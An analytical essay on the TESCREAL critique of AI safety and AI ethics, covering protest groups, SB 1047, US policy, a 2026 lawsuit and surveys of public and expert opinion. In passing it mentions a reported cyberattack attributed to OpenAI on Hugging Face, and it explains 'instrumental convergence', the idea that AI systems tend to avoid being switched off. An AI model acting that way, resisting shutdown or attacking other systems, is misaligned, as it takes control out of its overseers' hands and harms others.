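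Globaia comes closest to offering a programme. Its guide repeats the paper's call for tools with defined tasks. One example shows how the AGI race can harm such tools. The chief technology officer of Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, reported that investors backed out because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made his company obsolete, although the big models perform poorly in those languages.

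The guide ends by inviting readers to ask who is "holding" the threads that connect the ideologies, and an interactive map lets them click on a person to see affiliations and donations. One entry could mislead campaigners who don't read the note beneath it. The map lists $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy under Musk's company xAI, but the note explains that the money went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI. Without the note, campaigners could mistake a grant to a charity that warns about extinction for an investment in one of the companies racing to build AGI.

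### The same complaints without the acronym

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people, made most of the critics' policy argument in a position paper. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) criticises effective altruism and longtermism by name and links both to Silicon Valley's ambitions and politics, but its main text does not use the acronym TESCREAL or mention eugenics.

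They make three philosophical objections. The first is that people who talk about AGI treat a speculative technology as inevitable, and so ask how to align it instead of which AI systems people want. The second is that the arithmetic is falsely precise, because a survey of experts' hunches about an unprecedented event is not comparable to the measured frequency of a coin landing heads. The third is that multiplying small probabilities by enormous populations looks neutral but favours whatever is easy to count over dignity and justice.

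Loi and colleagues' most original argument is that human rights violations could erode democracy, and that a weakened democracy could fail to coordinate and so might not deal with a threat to its existence. They think longtermists neglect this route to catastrophe because it is harder to model than a misaligned machine, though they admit that showing such a bias would take empirical research. Longtermists could accept the argument without giving up their philosophy, since it is about which risks are largest. This makes it hard to accept Loi and colleagues' other claim, that near-term and longtermist perspectives are structurally at odds.

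They report that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich then became one of four senators leading the Senate's AI policy work. This is good evidence of access, but it does not show that the fellow changed the senator's mind.

They also argue that longtermist ethics suits companies because it focuses on risks that do not threaten their business. California's SB 1047, a year earlier, fits this argument poorly, because it addressed catastrophic risk and OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it.

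AlgorithmWatch's alternative consists of work it already does, such as developing ways to assess how a system affects fundamental rights, testing how chatbots handle elections, and investigating data centres and the conditions of the workers who train AI. AlgorithmWatch also accepts that future people matter and that long-term risks deserve attention, and a reader could support all of this without having an opinion about transhumanism.

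### Groups that want to stop AGI

Gebru and Torres want companies to stop trying to build AGI, and so do several protest groups. Despite this shared goal, the groups have a complicated relationship with the TESCREAL critique.

The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, taking up the idea of that spring's pause letter. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, the leaders of its American and British branches, Holly Elmore and Joseph Miller, came from the AI safety and effective altruist communities, although Elmore has become increasingly critical of them. The group wants governments to halt the largest general-purpose models until developers can prove them safe and they are under democratic control.

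PauseAI's *FAQ* doesn't mention TESCREAL, but it responds to a charge that Gebru and others have made, that AI companies promote fear of extinction to manipulate the public. It says that Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell "had no AI tech to push" and were giving warnings long before the companies, which joined in only in May 2023. PauseAI adds that businesses normally play down the dangers of their products, because danger attracts regulation and puts off customers.

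The timeline is a good answer to the claim that companies invented the fear, but a poor one to Gebru and Torres, who say that the people giving the early warnings helped create the companies. Altman, PauseAI's own exception, illustrates their point. He wrote about the existential risk of AI on his blog in 2015 and co-founded OpenAI the same year. The FAQ also cites OpenAI's promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety as a sign of sincerity, but OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024.

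The FAQ describes most of PauseAI's members as "techno-optimists" who were excited about AI and found it painful to conclude that it might kill everyone. This description seems to fit the kind of person Torres criticises. When Transformer published its guide, PauseAI supporters objected in the comments to being called "anti-AI", but apparently not to the label TESCREAL.

Stop AI is more radical, and Torres has openly supported it. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024, after PauseAI's leaders refused to let them organise illegal protests. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and gone on hunger strike. They have also turned against the rest of the AI safety movement. One climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference in February 2025 and called the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a murderer. Others have heckled at an event with Bengio and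 criticised Yudkowsky online. Torres appeared on the first episode of the group's podcast, posted a photograph in a "Stop AI" T-shirt and for a time displayed its stop-sign emoji on X.

Yet Stop AI, which Torres supports, does not argue for its demands in Torres's terms. In its proposal, the group asks governments to ban AGI permanently because nobody can prove that such a system would stay safe for ever. TESCREAL is not among the seven acronyms in the proposal's glossary. Stop AI also takes part of its case from Bostrom, Torres's standard example of a TESCREAList, and cites his *Superintelligence* several times.

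The proposal also combines the concerns of AI safety and AI ethics. Besides the ban on AGI, Stop AI wants to outlaw mass surveillance with AI, biased systems in fields such as insurance, and all AI-generated images, video, audio and text. The proposal would let members of a profession vote to keep an AI tool out of their work. Fear of extinction has not distracted this group, at least, from present harms.

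Stop AI's technical demands fit less well with what Gebru and Torres recommend. The group would first destroy every model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, roughly the amount used for GPT-4, and then lower the limit to 10¹². It says this would still allow single-purpose tools, and compares the lower limit to the power of IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. But Watson's power is measured in calculations per second, while the limit applies to the total used in training. Training AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took hundreds of thousands of times more calculations than the lower limit allows. That limit would therefore rule out the program for detecting crop diseases that Gebru and Torres give as an example of good AI.

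### Torres's case for a permanent ban

Torres explained the reasons for supporting a ban in a hostile Truthdig book review, *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. The book was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 bestseller in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a halt to the race for superintelligence. Torres calls it propaganda for the TESCREAL ideologies but agrees with much of its argument. Torres accepts that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but thinks nobody is close to building one.

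Torres disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether people could ever control such a system. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the problem is solvable in principle and that humanity should build superintelligence once someone has solved it. Torres's best evidence that they hold this view is a 2024 report from their research institute, which says that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic". Torres sides with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares a permanent guarantee of safety for self-modifying software to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison proves little, because the laws of thermodynamics rule out perpetual motion and nobody has found a similar law about software.

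Torres adds that even a controllable superintelligence would lead to extinction, because the posthumans it made possible would displace *Homo sapiens*. Torres calls this "digital eugenics" and cites remarks in which Yudkowsky muses about beings of light and an Earth cleared of people and kept as a park. Yudkowsky made these remarks in a rambling conversation and often qualified them with "maybe". The institute's report is stronger evidence because it is a considered statement.

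Torres, Yudkowsky and Soares would all vote for the same law today. Torres wants a permanent ban, while Yudkowsky and Soares want one that lasts until researchers know how to control superintelligence, so they would disagree about the law only once someone claimed to know how. Torres is right that readers of the book deserve to know what Yudkowsky and Soares hope will follow a halt. But their disagreement is too distant to give a campaigner choosing allies in 2026 much reason to refuse help.

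The review is also in tension with Torres's earlier position. Responding to the extinction statement in 2023, Torres described the AGI disaster as hypothetical and objected to spending money on preventing it. By 2025 Torres was arguing that anyone who builds superintelligence will eventually destroy humanity. Torres can still say that safety research is the wrong remedy, but the complaint that extinction is a distraction is now much weaker.

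Torres has long argued that utopian movements can turn violent, and warned in 2025 that people in the effective altruist community might begin to talk of targeted killings to prevent AGI. That November, however, Stop AI said that one of its own senior members had allegedly renounced non-violence and assaulted a colleague who tried to stop him buying weapons. OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices. Stop AI alerted the authorities, and both the group and Torres denounced him.

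One man's alleged conduct is weak evidence about a movement, and Stop AI pledges in its proposal never to turn violent. But the group believes that everyone is about to die, and it argues in the same proposal that protesters' criminal records won't matter "if we're all dead". It has no vision of a digital paradise. If a belief can make people reckless, fear of extinction may be enough, even without the posthuman utopia that Torres emphasizes so heavily. According to Fortune (2026), PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the April 2026 attack on Altman's home and said the suspect had never been a member, although he had been active on PauseAI's Discord server.

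A third group, ControlAI, lobbies politicians and has persuaded British MPs and peers to sign a statement on the risk of extinction. Its published plan devotes more than 500 words to criticising Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety. Resentment of effective altruist money is evidently common among people who fear AGI, and they express it without the TESCREAL critics' vocabulary.

### California's SB 1047

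In legislation, it is easy to mistake other attacks on AI safety advocates for the TESCREAL critique. Three arguments need separating:

- The TESCREAL critique targets accelerationists and safety advocates together. Its authors want companies to stop trying to build AGI.
- Attacks on "doomers" and effective altruists come mainly from investors, companies and officials who want AI built quickly. They target only the people who would slow it down. Techdirt describes effective accelerationists dismissing doubters in this way, as "decels" or "doomers".
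- Objections to a bill's content concern what its clauses would do, for instance to a university laboratory. They are as strong or as weak whoever wrote the bill.

The first two are easy to confuse because they share a lot of material, such as talk of cults and complaints about billionaires' money. The quickest way to tell them apart is to ask what the speaker wants done about AGI.

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the bill drew all the big AI companies into an argument about catastrophic risk. Its final version covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and protect whistleblowers. The bill was meant to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for example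 from a biological weapon or an attack on the power grid. The state's attorney general could have sued companies that broke the rules.

The bill's sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, an obvious target for critics of TESCREAL influence, but its best-known opponents made other arguments. OpenAI and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected to the bill's content. OpenAI wrote that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that this kind of regulation should be left to the federal government. Li argued that it would hurt open-source developers, universities and small companies. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, came closer to an attack on "doomers" when he blamed the bill on deluded think tanks and an illusory fear of extinction. But he complained that they stood in the way of research, while Gebru and Torres say the reverse.

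Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His veto message does not mention TESCREAL, effective altruism or longtermism. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public false confidence while smaller ones proved just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. His reasoning has something in common with the long-standing argument of AI ethics researchers that risk depends on use, but it does not depend on any claim about the sponsors' beliefs.

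The dispute over SB 1047 also showed that membership in the TESCREAL bundle is a poor predictor of policy positions. Torres places Musk, Anthropic, OpenAI and Andreessen's firm in the bundle. Musk supported the bill, and Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI opposed it and Andreessen's firm campaigned against it. Gebru and Torres's paper could be quoted on either side. Its criticism of longtermists gave readers a reason to distrust the longtermists' bill, but its argument that engineers cannot test an all-purpose system for safety gave them a reason to want a stricter one.

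### The White House and Congress

The Trump administration's attacks on AI safety advocates portrayed them as "doomers". In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. That October, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of frightening people to get regulations that suited it. In February 2026, during a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism.

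Sacks's accusation resembles Gebru and Torres's claim that companies use the language of safety to gather power. But Gebru wants governments to hold AI companies accountable for what they build, while Sacks wanted to remove rules that constrain them. Because Gebru and Torres regard Trump's second administration as supporting TESCREAL ideals, they would have to describe these attacks as one part of the TESCREAL bundle attacking another.

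In Congress, the immediate pressure for new laws in 2026 came from accidents. According to Platformer's *Congress proposes an AI kill switch*, lawmakers took an interest as details emerged of a cyberattack by OpenAI on the AI company Hugging Face. By early December, members had put forward three larger proposals, none of which is law. Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

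These proposals concern what models can do and what companies must demonstrate. Schiff's proposal would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, which is close to the accountability that Gebru and her "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors asked for in 2023. It would also let the government limit how fast AI's capabilities grow, a measure more often associated with AI safety advocates. Legislators can combine the two measures without deciding whether the people who first proposed them belong to the same movement.

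### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced AI models. They sued under California's laws against unfair business practices. Claims Journal reported that month, in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, that the suit cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

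Torres and Gebru see such warnings as ideology or a diversion, while the plaintiffs use them as evidence against the people who gave them. A company whose chief executive has publicly said that its product might threaten humanity cannot easily argue in court that nobody foresaw the danger. This argument does not depend on whether the executive got the idea from Bostrom or elsewhere.

The suit also reverses the distraction argument, because campaigners are using apocalyptic talk to hold companies responsible. It may still fail, since a judge could decide that a law against unfair business practices is the wrong way to stop a whole line of research.

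## Whether the critique changed opinion about AI safety

Nobody appears to have tested whether the TESCREAL critique changes what people think about AI safety. The best test would be an experiment in which researchers show the critique to randomly chosen participants, then ask all participants the same questions. It would also help if pollsters asked people each year whether they had heard of the label and what they thought of the movements. Public statements from people who say the critique changed their minds, if any exist, would be weaker evidence.

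Giersch, Liebertz and colleagues ran such an experiment on another disputed academic label in *Public Opinion Toward Critical Race Theory in Academia, Legislation, and Name*. They studied how support for banning critical race theory changes with the way a survey presents it, because the laws that politicians call "anti-CRT" have little in common with the academic theory. A TESCREAL version could give one group a plain description of what longtermists and transhumanists believe, a second group the same description with the acronym, and a third group both plus the history of eugenics. All three groups would then say how much they trust AI safety researchers and whether they support a pause. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the acronym, and comparing the second and third the effect of the eugenics claim.

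Public changes of mind are hard to find as well. Torres left longtermism, but before the acronym existed. Veatch said her film had changed the hearts of Trump voters, but gave no figures. Hanania and Brennan considered the critique at length, agreed with parts of it and kept their positions. The remaining evidence is research on related questions.

### Experiments on extinction headlines

The closest experiments test the distraction argument. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three, run online between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms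 or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing style the same across topics.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If extinction talk distracts people from immediate harms, those who had read about extinction should have rated these harms lower than the control group did.

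The extinction headlines mostly did not draw concern away from AI's immediate harms. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the smaller increase could be due to chance after correcting for the number of things tested. Every group in the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them.

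In the second experiment, however, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction. The third experiment measured the same thing in a larger sample and found no drop. The paper's title is therefore worded a little more firmly than its data justify, but a single unreplicated result is weak evidence for the distraction argument.

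A defender of that argument could more convincingly reply that Hoes and Gilardi measured worry. People can worry about several things at once, but a research funder has a fixed budget and a minister has limited time. Gebru and Torres complained about money, political attention and corporate accountability, and an online survey using five headlines is weak evidence about any of these. The experiments also did not test the influence of the TESCREAL label, since no participant read that longtermism descends from eugenics. The results therefore help to show whether one of the critics' claims is true, but not whether the critics have persuaded anyone.

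A público talk can change people's minds about AI risk, at least briefly. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk by Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something close to it, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

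The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, there was no control group, and one of the researchers was the speaker. Even so, the method requires few resources, and researchers could use it at a lecture by Gebru or a screening of *Ghost in the Machine*. The Harvard results suggest that any effect would be largest among newcomers.

### How few people know the movements

Most Americans have never heard of the movements the acronym covers. Rethink Priorities, a research group close to effective altruism, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. In the survey, 12% said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8% said the same of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. Only 1–2% showed that they knew of effective altruism when asked to explain it in their own words. Only 5% claimed to have heard of longtermism, fewer than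 for the invented term, and about as many claimed to know of Bostrom and MacAskill as of a fictitious person.

These figures have changed little since before the acronym existed. Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* used an April 2022 survey of 6,130 people, and the group kept polling afterwards. In October 2023, *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* estimated genuine awareness of effective altruism at about 3%, or 1% on a stricter test, and found no sign of a dramatic rise since May 2022. That period includes the collapse of FTX and the months when TESCREAL reached the newspapers.

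People who know effective altruism mostly like it. In the 2025 survey, 65–70% of them had a positive view and 20–28% a negative one. In *Pulse 2024*, about seven months earlier, 51% of those who clearly knew what it was had a positive view and 38% a negative one. The apparent recovery is based on few people (1% of 5,600 is about 56), and Rethink Priorities did not consider the difference reliable.

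The researchers also described effective altruism to people who had never heard of it. Of these, 57% liked the idea and 7% disliked it, a slightly less favourable result than in 2024. The critique probably did not cause the decline, because people who have not heard of effective altruism are unlikely to have read an attack on it. The decline was also steepest among Republicans, older people and those with less education, whereas the articles about TESCREAL appeared largely in left-wing magazines and academic journals.

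So the label cannot have directly changed public opinion much, but it could still have influenced the few people who edit newspapers, advise legislators or choose a research field. Rethink Priorities found that effective altruism was better known among people who had attended elite universities, and the critique probably has a similar audience. A national poll would not show a change of mind among a few hundred of them.

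### Public concern about AI since 2022

Americans became much more worried about AI at about the time the acronym appeared. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that the share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. The whole increase came between mid-December 2022 and early August 2023, according to the survey dates given by the Pew Research Center (2026). In those months ChatGPT became popular, OpenAI released GPT-4, and the pause letter and the extinction statement made headlines. Nobody could separate the effect of these events from that of an acronym few people had heard.

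Since then the figure has stayed between 50% and 52%, most recently in June 2026, while the label spread from newspaper columns to a documentary on public television. The trend cannot show that the critique had no effect, either. If 1% of American adults read the critique and all of them stopped worrying about AI as a result, the national figure would fall by at most one percentage point. Pew's 2026 survey had a margin of error of 1.8 points, so it could miss a change of that size.

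The average can also stay flat while age groups move sharply in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Worry about jobs is a likelier reason for the rise among under-30s than ideas about posthumans, since 73% of them now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years earlier. Nobody knows what the figures would have been without Gebru and Torres's critique.

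Another drawback of Pew's question is that the critique could push the answer either way, because a reader who accepts it might worry more about AI companies and less about extinction. Questions about extinction alone are therefore more useful. In early April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% in YouGov's poll that November and 39% in a 2024 YouGov poll. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* summarises a survey from the end of 2024 in which it was 36%.

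Fear of extinction was thus falling while general concern held steady. A successful TESCREAL critique would have produced this pattern, but a simpler possible explanation is that the worry faded with the news. The first of these polls took place less than two weeks after the date on the pause letter and within days of Yudkowsky's article in Time, when the subject was unusually prominent. In 2025, when the label was in wider use than ever, YouGov found that fear of extinction had risen again since March.

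Party differences also suggest that the critique did not have a strong influence. It circulated mostly on the left, so if it had convinced many readers that worrying about extinction is a distraction, Democrats should worry about it less than Republicans. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans feared that some technology would end the human race. However, the question did not mention AI, and Democrats may have been thinking of climate change or nuclear weapons.

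Trust in companies is closer to what the critics care about. According to Gallup (2026), 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but more than in 2023 and 2024. Trust grew from 2023 to 2025, while journalists were taking up a critique that is largely about the people who run AI companies.

Campaigners on AI risk have moved towards the subjects that AI ethics researchers prefer. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. This is advice about which messages work, and someone who thinks extinction is the greatest danger could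 follow it without changing that opinion, although a critic could take it as a concession.

### AI researchers

Specialists are more likely than the public to have met the critique, but the surveys of them do not include questions about it. The largest, from 2023, covered 2,778 AI researchers' views on the future of the field. Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. The mean was much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Scientific American published a criticism of the survey headlined *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Hoes and Gilardi also cite a 5% median from an earlier survey, conducted years before the acronym appeared. The questions were worded differently, so the matching medians do not prove that opinion stayed the same,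 but there is no sign of a collapse in concern.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 specialists and received 111 replies. Of those who replied, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstate those risks and 42% thought AGI was too far away to worry about. The least worried tended to know the least about AI safety. Only 21% of all respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off.

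A low response rate makes these percentages unreliable, particularly since people who care about a subject are more likely to answer a survey on it. The survey also could not detect whether researchers had adopted the TESCREAL critique, because none of its nine statements concerns the beliefs, donors or history of people who warn about AI risk. Field took the statements from objections that AI experts had raised in 42 interviews, part of a series from 2022, before the acronym existed. They include the objections that future AIs will be mere tools, that people can always switch them off, and that safety work wastes time. Researchers evidently had many reasons to doubt AI risk before Gebru and Torres offered another.

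Field also had participants read a short text, either one of three warnings about technology or a neutral news article, and found that it barely changed their views. If a warning from Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, does not change specialists' minds, the TESCREAL label probably will not do so quickly either.

Experts who consider many risks together don't divide neatly into the two camps. In the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over several rounds. Even assuming that companies and governments take practical precautions, they gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030. These were dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental damage, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. Safety researchers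 usually emphasize the first two, and Gebru has written or spoken about most of the rest.

### Relations between AI ethics and AI safety

The label could have made AI ethics and AI safety researchers less willing to work together, which might have done harm or good. Bristow and colleagues think the conflict affects how much people in the field can trust one another. They list grievances on both sides. Ethics researchers say that companies punished some of them for raising concerns and that safety researchers gloated over their own press coverage. Safety researchers say that critics use insults like "fetish" and "fearmongering" instead of arguments, and they regard the TESCREAL charge as unfair.

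But Bristow and colleagues also say that the tensions were several years old when the pause letter appeared, and they trace much of the quarrel to a disagreement about facts. Safety researchers think that people will eventually be able to build AI agents they cannot control, and ethics researchers think this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Anyone who thinks it very unlikely will consider money spent on the problem wasted, whatever they believe about transhumanism's links to eugenics.

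The co-authorship data cannot show whether the acronym widened the gap between the camps. Roytburg and Miller pooled papers from 2020 to 2025 into one network, so their figure for collaboration within each camp does not separate the years before and after 2023. They suggest that the distraction argument and the complaint about vague ethical demands lie behind the separation, but they did not test this. Splitting the same papers by year would show whether the gap widened after the spring of 2023, though the boom in language models could also explain such a change.

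When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from their network, the share of collaborations within a single camp rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. This suggests that contact between the fields depends on a small number of people, so a quarrel that put off even a few dozen of them could damage it. Interviewing those people would reveal more about the label's effect than another survey of thousands.

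### The FTX explanation

People and organisations that stopped using the name "effective altruist" after November 2022 had a good reason apart from the critique, so the change isn't clear evidence that the critique worked. FTX collapsed that month, four months before Torres introduced the acronym, and effective altruism's most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, turned out to be a fraud. Far more people heard about the collapse than about the acronym. In the 2025 survey, 16% of Americans said they knew of FTX and 20% knew of Bankman-Fried, compared with the 1–2% who understood what effective altruism was.

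The same survey contains some direct evidence that the FTX scandal hurt effective altruism's reputation. Among people who clearly knew what effective altruism was, those who had also heard of FTX rated the movement 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. This is only a correlation, because people who remember FTX probably follow business and technology news closely and so are also the most likely to have come across TESCREAL. Rethink Priorities did not ask whether they had. By early 2026 companies had a third reason for caution, since the American defence secretary was using "effective altruism" as an accusation against Anthropic.

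Someone leaving effective altruism would therefore be evidence of the critique's influence only if they gave it as a reason, or had stayed through the FTX scandal and left after reading Gebru and Torres. Even then, they might not have changed their mind about AI safety. Someone can be embarrassed by effective altruism and still expect AI to be dangerous, and PauseAI and Stop AI both have members like this.

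### Torres and Gebru since 2023

Torres's own warnings about AI now sound more like those of AI safety advocates. In 2023 Torres called an AGI catastrophe hypothetical, but in May 2026 Torres told Religion News Service that even in the best case the AGI race would leave humanity "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". Surveys of AI researchers use similar wording in a question about extinction or "permanent and severe disempowerment".

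The change is smaller than it looks, because Torres was worried about technology long before the acronym existed. Brennan quotes a passage in which Torres wrote that, at the current rate of technological development, a global catastrophe was "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if", and that technology was far more likely to cause human extinction than to prevent it. By 2024 Torres supported a moratorium on AI research, which fits that view. The 2023 articles on the extinction statement now look like the exception. In them, Torres attacked particular people's warnings, and in doing so played down a danger that Torres has described both before and since.

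Torres and safety advocates such as Yudkowsky now agree that the AI race should stop and that it would probably end with humanity disappearing. They still disagree about whether anyone could learn to control a superintelligence. Torres says no one could, but relies mainly on Yampolskiy, who is himself an AI safety researcher and, according to Field, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%.

This complicates Brennan's claim that the real dispute is about facts. Torres and the longtermists still disagree about how soon anyone could build superintelligence, but they now have similar views on what would happen if someone did. Their sharpest disagreement is now over the philosophical question of whether a universe of happy digital minds would be a triumph or a catastrophe.

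Gebru's argument has changed less. In the 2024 paper, she repeats the recommendation she made at Stanford in February 2023, to build systems for defined tasks. She dismisses extinction warnings as a diversion and also holds that AGI is unsafe to build. These views are compatible because a product can be dangerous in ordinary ways without threatening human survival.

### Dismissals of AI as hype

Some early criticism depended on the claim that AI could do little. Bristow and colleagues record critics calling large language models "spicy autocorrect", and Hayes thought AGI was about as distant as a colony on Mars.

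AI's progress has since made those descriptions less accurate. Kestin and Soares note that AI reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, more than a decade earlier than forecasters expected. They add that AI has made new contributions to theoretical physics and increasingly works on its own as an agent.

This progress does not refute the other arguments that critics made under the heading of hype. A machine that can prove theorems need not be conscious, and its makers are still responsible for what it does. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, said in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Success at mathematics does not show whether she or Yudkowsky is right. But safety advocates always assumed in their warnings that AI would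 become very capable, and they predicted this much better than the people who called it autocorrect.
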